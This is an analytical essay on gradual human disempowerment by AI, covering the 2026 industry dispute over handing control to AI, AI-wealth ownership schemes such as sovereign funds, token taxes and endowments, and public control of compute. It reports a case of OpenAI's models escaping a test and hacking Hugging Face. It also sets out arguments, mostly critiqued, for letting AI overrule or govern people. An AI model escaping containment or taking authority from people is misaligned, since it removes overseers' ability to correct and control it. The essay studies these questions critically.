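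People can have influence to lose without controlling civilisation as a whole, as the telephone operators did before dial switching. Cowen's question is still a good one, because humanity has never had that much control.

The point about collusion doesn't address most of the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues, who blame competition. Rival systems that never cooperate could still bid up the price of land or push supervised companies out of a market. Cowen's case on decentralisation is stronger. Rivalry between many AI owners would make power concentration less likely, and courts or newspapers could play one owner off against another. But more rivals also make it harder to agree to slow down, so decentralisation could make competition harsher even as it protects people from a dictator.

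### Whether a better judge should decide

Davidson also questions whether losing control would be bad. He calls people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares letting them overrule wise AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake if AI is aligned with people's interests.

People can get good results without having a say, though the two usually go together. A patient under anaesthetic has no say in the operation, but she chose the surgeon and will wake up. Her consent makes this different from domination, as the players' consent does in Bales's example of the basketball coach. Most delegation to AI could work like this. A city that lets AI time its traffic lights gives up nothing important if it can see the queues and switch back.

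The ability to overrule an AI judge can matter more than how accurate it is. Suppose a council makes one decision a year, gets 20 percent of them wrong, and corrects each mistake after a year. If a mistake does 10 units of harm a year, the council's mistakes do an average of 2 units of harm per decision. An AI judge that errs only 5 percent of the time, but whose mistakes last ten years because nobody can overrule it, does an average of 5. The AI would do less harm than the council only if its mistakes lasted less than four years.

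The strongest proposals for handing over control would give up this safeguard. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), which criticizes the idea, quotes an essay by the writer Scott Alexander. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, Alexander would let it choose a direction for humanity, with the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how people could establish that it was safe, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this. An AI that regularly asked for consent and stepped down when people refused would answer part of her objection, but somebody would need the power to make it step down.

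Some people would accept a peaceful loss of control even to AI with different goals. They compare it to the industrial revolution, when aristocrats lost much of their influence but many stayed comfortable and most other people gained. They argue that AI systems may also deserve a say if they have feelings and interests, and that people could live on their property and trade, as retired people do. The comparison is strongest on fairness, because a boundary between biological and artificial minds may be arbitrary. But the people who gained from the aristocrats' decline could certainly suffer and benefit, while nobody knows whether AI systems can. People would also need something to trade, and their property would be safe only while the more powerful side respected it.

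A few people go further and welcome human extinction if something better follows. Teslo describes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis in which humanity's purpose is to create its successors. Teslo thinks this view is uncommon even in San Francisco, and far less common there than support for putting a benevolent AI in charge.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to quarrel publicly over these arguments in the autumn of 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that AI would take over running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, and added, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." In November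 he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own.

On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that rival executives were attacking the idea. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

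Mills listed earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted AI systems that would lead scientific research and give orders to people, and described a possible economy in which AI distributed resources based on what it thought worth rewarding in humans. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide that came out in a court case described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the company ever fully approved the slide and finds Amodei's public position consistent.

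Amodei replied the same day that he did not want people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and called the suggestion "absurd". He said AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro writes that Axios told Newsweek it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

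Amodei distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling government by AI "a terrible idea", the same phrase Castro quotes Altman using about a gradual handover. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him saying that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Both sides had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, because public hostility to AI was growing and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before.

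Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handing over control, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one observer's impression of a community with no clear membership.

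Amodei and Altman both say that people should govern. Gradual disempowerment is a problem for both, because it could result from the task automation their companies sell. A ministry can let AI draft its rules, decide its cases and advise the minister, one task at a time, without any official ever voting to let AI govern. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that its AI system, Claude, was already writing over 90 percent of the company's code in September. Amodei accepts that some automation may need limits, especially the use of AI to build more capable AI without enough human supervision.

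### Evidence that would separate the views

Kulveit and colleagues need several things to be true at once, and most of them are open to observation.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight is a serious handicap | Companies run entirely by AI take customers from supervised rivals | Supervised companies keep up because people catch costly mistakes |
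| Leaders can't agree to hold back | Rivals sign limits and then cheat undetected | Rivals allow inspections and keep limits that cost them money |
| Organisations can't take decisions back | A practice week without AI stops essential work | Staff keep essential work going after some preparation |
| AI serves institutions over their heads | A minister orders a change and the AI's decisions barely move | Its decisions follow the order |
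| AI-made culture changes people's goals | Long exposure makes people give up control they had wanted to keep | People notice the effect and switch to other sources |

Findings on the first two rows would help most in determining whether everyone could lose influence. If oversight takes few resources, firms and states can keep people in charge without falling behind. If it takes many but leaders can enforce an agreement, a small group probably keeps control, as Davidson expects.

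Employment so far provides little evidence about either. Ball argues that if someone who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago had been told what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there is. This is a fair point against predictions of rapid change, but a slow process could look much the same at this stage. He accepts that he would have to reconsider if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, in which case "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

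A test of whether leaders can hold back may come sooner. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz doubts that any plan to build superintelligence and stay in charge of it would be stable, and thinks the only real alternative to handing over control is not to build it. He quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who says that embracing AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goal. If OpenAI or a rival turned down a profitable system to stay within an agreed limit, that would be evidence against roon's view.

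## Spreading ownership of AI wealth

If the income from machines goes to their owners, as Davidson expects, making everyone an owner might stop a few people from ending up with all the power. Politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to do this in 2026. Most would pay people without giving them much say over AI companies. People who live off a modest holding would also own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, even if nobody took anything from them.

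### Income, votes and the right to sell

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits and a vote at shareholder meetings, and the owner can sell it. Companies can split these rights, and Anthropic did so for its stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the public could buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which earn the same profits but have no vote except where the law requires one. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share that earns nothing and carries 50.1 percent of the vote. In its filing, the company warned Class A buyers that their votes would generally not change the result.

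But the founders don't control the board. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects three of the seven directors, and a separate trust with no claim on the profits elects the other four. Small investors have the most influence when the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, because that share is then split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

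Contracts, as well as votes, can give someone influence over a company. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers, some of them large shareholders, have contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses its rent. There is no evidence that they have used these contracts to pressure it, but a supplier with no votes may still have more influence over Anthropic than a teacher who owns ten voting shares.

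Letting people sell their shares can help them, but it can also ruin a plan to spread ownership. They can sell to pay for an emergency or get through a long strike, but people who are short of money sell first. Between 1992 and 1994 the Russian government gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for less than $20, and managers and dealers bought them up.

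In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives partly by making about 80,000 of them shareholders in new corporations. The shares pay dividends and carry votes, but holders can't sell them unless the shareholders vote to allow it. Half a century later, the corporations still belong overwhelmingly to Alaska Natives.

The main proposals for AI wealth divide these rights in different ways:

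| Proposal | What a citizen receives | Who votes the shares | Who can sell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual account | The returns on her own account | Usually the company that manages the investments | The account holder, sometimes only from a certain age |
| Citizens' fund | Payments or public services, as politicians decide | The fund's managers | The fund's managers, within the law |
| Government stake in AI companies | Whatever the government passes on | Officials | The government |
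| Profit-sharing pledge by a company | Whatever the recipient of the money passes on | The company's existing shareholders | The existing shareholders |
| Tax on AI that pays for cash transfers | A payment set by law | The company's existing shareholders | The existing shareholders |

### The proposals of 2026

Under a 2025 law, the United States already puts $1,000 into an individual "Trump Account" for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and the child can't normally withdraw it before turning 18. Officials have discussed adding shares in AI companies, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. If the $1,000 grew by 10 percent a year, it would be worth about $5,600 by the time the child turned 18. That would pay for some training or a used car, but it wouldn't replace a wage.

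OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens. The fund is one of several policy ideas in the document that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". The Decoder reports that the document also recommends higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Other AI companies would give similar stakes, and Congress would probably have to approve, according to a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times' reporting, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December,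 a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each American. A fund that paid out a twentieth of its value each year would send each person about $9.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including makers of AI chips, data centres and advanced robots. They would pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to a federal fund, halving each existing owner's stake. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would owe the fund an equal number, keeping the public's stake at half.

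A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could come from one party. The directors chosen by the commission could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Sanders says in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no". Half the votes would be enough to block a shareholder resolution, but not to pass one.

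Citizens would have no vote in these companies. They would elect a president and senators, who would choose commissioners. The commissioners would choose directors to supervise executives, who might rely on AI for most of their decisions. Unless each group learned enough to judge the next, the commission would have little real authority over any of the industry, despite its formal authority over half of it. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. But the Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021, so a president might gain more control over the commission than Sanders intends.

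The payments also look fragile. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, and Sanders estimates initial payments of about $1,000 per person. For 340 million people, that comes to $340 billion a year, which implies a fund worth $6.8 trillion. According to Roll Call, the fund couldn't sell its shares and would depend on dividends. Since it would own only half of each company, those companies would have to pay $680 billion a year in dividends, more than the S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet.

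Investors would have a reason to put their money into companies outside the United States. Someone who bought a tenth of an American start-up would own only a twentieth once the company's AI sales passed the threshold. The bill has rules to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax, but it can't make investors start the next company in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that existing owners could also challenge the transfer in court as unconstitutional. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

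President Trump has spoken of making the public "a partner" in AI companies, but the White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service also reports that China's state investments in AI firms often come with a right to take part in decisions, and that Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI companies in 2026. Such stakes can give a state more power over AI even if its citizens gain no more power over the state.

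Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may offer the government stakes as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The American Action Forum warns in *AI Brought to You by the Feds* that a government with shares in the leading companies would have reason to protect them from new competitors. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

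A public that lives on AI profits might demand less regulation of AI, and this conflict of interest would be hard to avoid. If a safety rule lowered the value of Sanders's fund by a tenth, each American would lose about $100 a year, or $400 for a family of four, and opponents of the rule would publicize the loss. Public ownership of data centres would create a similar conflict.

### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

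Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and to bar politicians from spending the principal. The governor appoints the six trustees who oversee the fund. Residents have no vote on its investments and no share they could sell.

At first, public support protected the dividend. In 1999, when the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, more than 80 percent said no. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, cutting it from more than $2,000 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, citing a statute that set out how to calculate the payment. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the legislature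 had to approve the dividend each year like other spending and that the governor could veto it.

The payment has since varied with the politics of each budget. Sanders's bill lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and American prices have more than tripled since. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax and now pays for much of its government from the fund's earnings, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and police.

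The constitution protected the fund itself, but only an ordinary law protected the payments. Sanders's bill has the same weakness, because Congress would have to approve the payments in legislation and could reduce them in a bad year.

The dividend hasn't stopped Alaskans from working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on overall employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that people spent their dividends locally, which created enough jobs to make up for anyone who chose to work less. A later study by Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer found that women worked slightly fewer hours in the months after a payment. These results are reassuring about payments of one or two thousand dollars a year, but they can't show what people would do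 with an income large enough to live on.

Norway saves far more per person and pays nobody a dividend. Its fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Parliament sets the rules, the finance ministry is responsible for the fund, and part of the central bank invests it entirely abroad. Under a 2001 guideline, the government may use the national budget to spend the fund's expected return after inflation. Ministers first estimated that return at 4 percent and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017, though the government spent more than that during the pandemic. Three percent of the fund is over $10,000 per person each year, which Norwegians receive through public spending on hospitals, pensions and roads.

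Norwegians have much more say over this money than Alaskans' small cheques might suggest is possible, but they have it as voters. The fund itself has modest influence over companies. It owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and must stay a minority owner in each company. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than three quarters of the votes were in favour.

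That same month, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the fund sells its shares in certain companies. Ministers feared that the rules might force it to drop some of the largest American technology companies, which provide much of its return. Parliament suspended the rules even though Norway could afford to lose that income better than almost any other country.

### Pledges and taxes without ownership

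A company could also promise to share its profits while keeping its ownership as it is. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding commitment by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The company signs early, when the promise costs it little because it probably won't have to pay. The threshold is set relative to world economic output, so ordinary success doesn't trigger the clause.

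Suppose a clause requires a company to pay out 20 percent of its profits above 1 percent of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person on Earth. It could keep the other $1.84 trillion, and the recipients would have no say over its AI.

Someone also has to hold a company to its promise to share profits. OpenAI announced in 2019 that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It abolished the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. That stake may be worth more than the nonprofit's claim to returns above the cap, but the public, for whose benefit the nonprofit exists, had no vote on the exchange.

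Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, according to Lichtenberg. The company has also put about 5 percent of its stock, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund has money to give away but no general vote, because its shares are Class N. The founders could give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares under the share structure and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

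Taxes don't depend on a company's goodwill. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose taxing AI where customers buy it. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. A 10 percent token tax would raise 10 cents on a $1 sale. A company can move its profits to a low-tax country more easily than it can move its customers. Because the tax applies where customers buy, countries with no AI industry could collect it too.

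The tax office would need to know how many tokens people had bought, and an AI company could under-report the number. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the count from outside. If that failed, the tax office would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would examine the system itself. The rates would vary between models and languages, because models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. A business that runs a model on its own computers has no cloud company to check it, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

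A larger limitation is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI that one business sells to another, because taxing it could discourage investment. An insurer that had replaced its whole staff with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it used, while a student would pay tax on the AI that helps with her essay. For a 10 percent tax to give every American $1,000 a year, consumers would have to buy $3.4 trillion worth of tokens annually, about a tenth of current US output.

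Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for a period in which people have lost much of their wage income but still do most of the consuming. If AI-run companies later bought most goods and services from one another, a tax on people's purchases would apply to a shrinking part of the economy. Irwin and colleagues also urge governments to act before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. A state that relied on token taxes for its revenue would already have lost part of that incentive.

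### How a holding shrinks

Imagine a woman who owns shares worth *W* in a world whose total wealth is *T*. Her shares earn a return *r*. She reinvests a fraction *s* of it and lives on the rest, so after a year she owns *W*(1 + *sr*). If total wealth grows at a rate *g*, it becomes *T*(1 + *g*). Her share of the world's wealth has therefore changed by a factor of

(1 + *sr*)/(1 + *g*)

Suppose *r* and *g* are both 10 percent and she reinvests 60 percent of her return. The factor is 1.06/1.10, or about 0.964. After 20 years she has about 48 percent of the share she started with. Her holding is worth more than three times as much as before, and she can spend more each year than she used to. But she has undergone the mildest form of relative disempowerment, because other owners have grown richer faster and can outbid her for land or spend more on lobbying.

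To keep her share of total wealth, an investor would have to reinvest *g*/*r* of her return, where *g* is the growth rate of total wealth and *r* is her rate of return. If the two rates were equal, she would have to reinvest all of it, leaving nothing to spend. If her investments earned 15 percent while total wealth grew at 10 percent, she could spend a third of her return and still keep her share. Not everyone can do this at once, because investors as a group can't beat the average return.

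People who are already rich would keep more of their share because they can live on a smaller fraction of their returns. A household with $500,000 that needs its whole $50,000 return to live on would keep only 15 percent of its original share after 20 years. Someone with $10 billion who spent a tenth of her return each year, starting at $100 million, would keep 83 percent. Her wealth would go from 20,000 times the household's to about 112,000 times.

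Public funds face the same choice between spending and maintaining their share. With returns and growth still at 10 percent, a fund that paid out 3 percent of its value each year, as Norway's guideline allows, would keep 58 percent of its share after 20 years. At 5 percent, roughly the rate Alaska uses, it would keep 39 percent. New oil money would slow the decline. Sanders's fund would keep half of each company it taxed because of the matching rule, but it would own no part of foreign rivals.

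These rates are far above past economic growth. If total wealth grew at 3 percent a year, a holding that returned 3 percent and paid out two fifths of that return would keep 79 percent of its original share of the total after 20 years. Ordinary owners would therefore get richer in a fast-growing AI economy, but their share of total wealth would shrink much faster than it would at 3 percent growth.

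### Who can buy shares in AI companies

People who can't buy into the fastest-growing companies may earn less than the average return. If the woman in the example earned 8 percent while total wealth grew 10 percent, her share would fall to 38 percent of its starting value instead of 48 percent.

American rules let private companies sell shares mainly to professional investors and to people who are well off, such as those with more than $1 million besides their home. Anthropic's listing let everyone else buy shares in one leading developer. About 15 percent of the shares in the offering went to individual investors, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). The offering raised about $81 billion, so individuals bought roughly $12 billion worth. Parry (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported a planned price of up to $78 a share, which valued the company at as much as $1.41 trillion.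 The final price of $83 implies a value of about $1.5 trillion, so individuals got less than 1 percent of the company through the offering.

They also arrived late. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so earlier owners had already made most of the gain. OpenAI remains private. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. It has since moved the date to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

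Ordinary investors were never completely shut out of private AI companies. Anyone with a pension invested in Amazon or Google's parent company already indirectly owned a tiny part of Anthropic, because Amazon holds 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent. More stock market listings of AI companies would help people with savings but do little for the poorer half of American households, who have hardly anything to invest.

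### The English aristocracy and AI investors

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (January 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital would not be enough to keep people in charge. His main example is the English landed aristocracy. Before the industrial revolution, they owned the most important form of wealth, dominated Parliament and could afford to invest in whatever came next. Manufacturers and financiers still overtook them. Millidge expects much the same to happen to human owners if they contribute nothing to an economy that AI systems build and run.

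The landowners' decline was slow at first and then fairly quick. In the 1870s fewer than 7,000 people still owned about four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Cheap American grain roughly halved the price of wheat by the 1890s, and farm rents fell. In 1894 the government introduced a new tax on inherited estates, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto laws. Many landowners sold their estates over the following decades.

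Industry made some landowners richer than ever, because they had coal under their fields or their fields became part of London. The Grosvenor family, for example, still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia. The families who suffered most had nearly all their money in farmland. An ordinary investor today can avoid that mistake with an index fund, which buys a small part of every large listed company.

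Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a strong answer to the claim that people will lose their money because they can't understand the economy. A Victorian duke who knew nothing about cotton mills had no AI adviser. An owner with one could tell it to make as much money as possible and never check on it, so she wouldn't lose out to competitors by being ignorant or slow.

Good advice can raise her return, but she still has to live on part of it. The AI must also be aligned with her rather than with the bank that provides it. Suppose it costs her one percentage point of return a year, through fees or poor choices that she never notices. With *g* at 10 percent, she would lose 17 percent of her share in 20 years, even if she reinvested all her returns. And if she never checks on her AI, she receives income but doesn't control how her money is used, so it might finance projects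 she would have hated.

The aristocrats also lost because voters taxed them and other people gained control of the law. An adviser can't do much about that, since owners still need a government willing to protect their property.

### When the state pays everyone

Kulveit and colleagues' warning about redistribution applies most directly to cash payments. A worker who offends the government may lose one job and find another, but if wages have disappeared and one agency pays everyone, a person whose payments stop may have no other income. The agency wouldn't have to stop many payments to make people cautious about joining a protest.

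Even popular payments can come with conditions. Alaska denies a year's dividend to anyone the state sentenced or imprisoned for a felony during the previous year. Most voters probably think this is fair. Those people now lose about $1,000, but the same rule would be far harsher if the dividend were everyone's only income.

Davidson proposes giving people endowments that must stay invested. Each person would own capital outright and live on part of its return, without having to ask the state for money every year. An endowment would keep paying its owner until legislators passed a law to take it away, whereas Alaska's dividend goes out only if they approve it. Governments find it harder to confiscate property openly than to leave a payment out of a budget.

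The rule against selling would prevent a repeat of the Russian vouchers. It would also have to cover promises of future income, because a lender could buy the future payments from a person's endowment. American finance companies already buy the yearly payments that injured people receive from legal settlements, often for much less than they are worth, and most states now require a judge to approve such deals.

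A worthwhile endowment would be expensive. Giving $100,000 to each of about 267 million American adults would take $26.7 trillion in assets, around four fifths of the country's yearly output. At a 10 percent return with 60 percent reinvested, each person would receive $4,000 in the first year and almost $13,000 a year after two decades. If the economy grew at 10 percent, each person's share of total wealth would still halve over those two decades. Reinvesting more would protect more of that share but leave people less to live on. The endowment would give people a say in companies only if they kept their voting rights and had the time and information to use them.

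The state would still keep the records and run the courts. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against truckers who had blockaded central Ottawa, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. A federal judge ruled in 2024, long after the protest ended, that the use of those powers was unjustified. Endowments would make it harder for a government to cut people off, but they would need courts that could act within days and officials who obeyed their rulings.

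## Public control of computing power

AI systems can't work without chips, so a government that can shut down a data centre can stop any AI running there. This gives it more direct control over AI than owning shares would. Citizens have much less control. Many Americans voted in 2026 on whether companies could build data centres nearby, but no public ballot has covered what the chips inside should be used for. US state laws that identify the most powerful AI by its training compute also miss some leading models.

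### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a trained model onto a drive, and no government can reliably find or recover the copies. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which suppliers can refuse to deliver and inspectors can count. The chips also need a building with a large power supply, which outsiders can spot.

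Few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC did about 90 percent of the most advanced contract chipmaking, and Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips at over 90 percent. If the American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments agreed on a rule, almost every buyer of advanced chips would have to follow it, including buyers in countries whose voters had no say in it.

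Compute is still easy to find. *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI builds from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, at 86 sites. A government with inspectors should be able to find much more. Ownership has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

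The amount of AI compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped chips developed with Google that had as much compute as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a public computer that started with 1 percent of the total and never expanded would hold about 0.15 percent two years later.

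### Public data centres

A government that owns a data centre can decide who uses it and for what. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in July 2025, cost £225 million. The University of Bristol runs it, and researchers apply for time. Voters elect the government that funds the machine but don't choose its projects. If the university broke the terms, ministers could stop the funding and bring in another operator.

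California may build something similar. Its 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute, though the legislature has to fund it first.

Public computers have far less computing power than private ones. The table shows how long Broadcom, at its third-quarter rate, would take to ship as much compute as each public computer has, assuming that each of the newer chips in the planned projects matches 2.3 H100s.

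| Public project | Chips | Time for Broadcom to ship as much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain, opened 2025 | 5,448 | 6 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany, opened 2025 | About 24,000 | 27 hours |
| Solstice, United States, announced 2025 | 100,000 newer chips | 11 days |
| Up to five EU "gigafactories", proposed 2025 | About 500,000 newer chips | 53 days |

Public data centres of this size help universities do research they couldn't otherwise afford. They give a government little leverage over AI companies, which could carry on as before if every public machine were shut down. Private partners would also help build the gigafactories and would expect a say in how they are used.

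### Licences above a threshold

Under a licensing system, a company would need a regulator's permission to train or run a model that uses more than a set amount of compute. Elected legislators would set the threshold, and the regulator would decide each case. If a company went ahead without permission, the government could order its cloud supplier to cut off its access.

American laws are much milder. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. In California, a large developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish its safety plan and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a licence. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure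 cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

The European Union uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and has stronger penalties. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the European market and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the first serious challenge for California's AI safety law, SB 53, but the law didn't cover the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said it was a mistake to settle for the narrower one. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August,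 according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### A compute allowance for every citizen

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of the compute that runs a future AI model. People could use their slice, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. No country has tried this.

An equal share would be small at first. In January 2026, the world had AI compute equivalent to more than 15 million H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If that total has grown 2.6-fold a year since, it is now about 36 million, or one chip for every 230 people. Each person could use an H100 for about six minutes a day. Averaged over the day, that is roughly 1/2,300 of the computing speed of a human brain, on the lower of the estimates Restrepo uses. If growth continued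 at the same rate, an equal share would match a brain in about eight years on that estimate and 13 on the higher one.

The compute allowance could restore something like the power to strike. In Restrepo's model, a strike by every worker would barely reduce output once compute was abundant enough. If citizens held a tenth of that compute and all withdrew it, output would fall by almost a tenth. Each person could decide whether to join without approval from a minister or board.

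This would work only if people could withhold their share in practice. Someone short of money might rent hers out for 20 years for cash now, much as many Russians sold their vouchers, so the law would have to keep leases short. The chips would also sit in a cloud company's building, and people at home couldn't tell if the company kept them running during a compute strike. They would need independent meters and a court that could order the chips shut off within hours. A government that feared the strike could also suspend the allowance by law.

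### Local consent to new sites

Local voters have more power over compute than citizens get from any of the other schemes so far. By 13 November 2026, Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centres that year, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Most of the votes came on 3 November. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states that day (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026).

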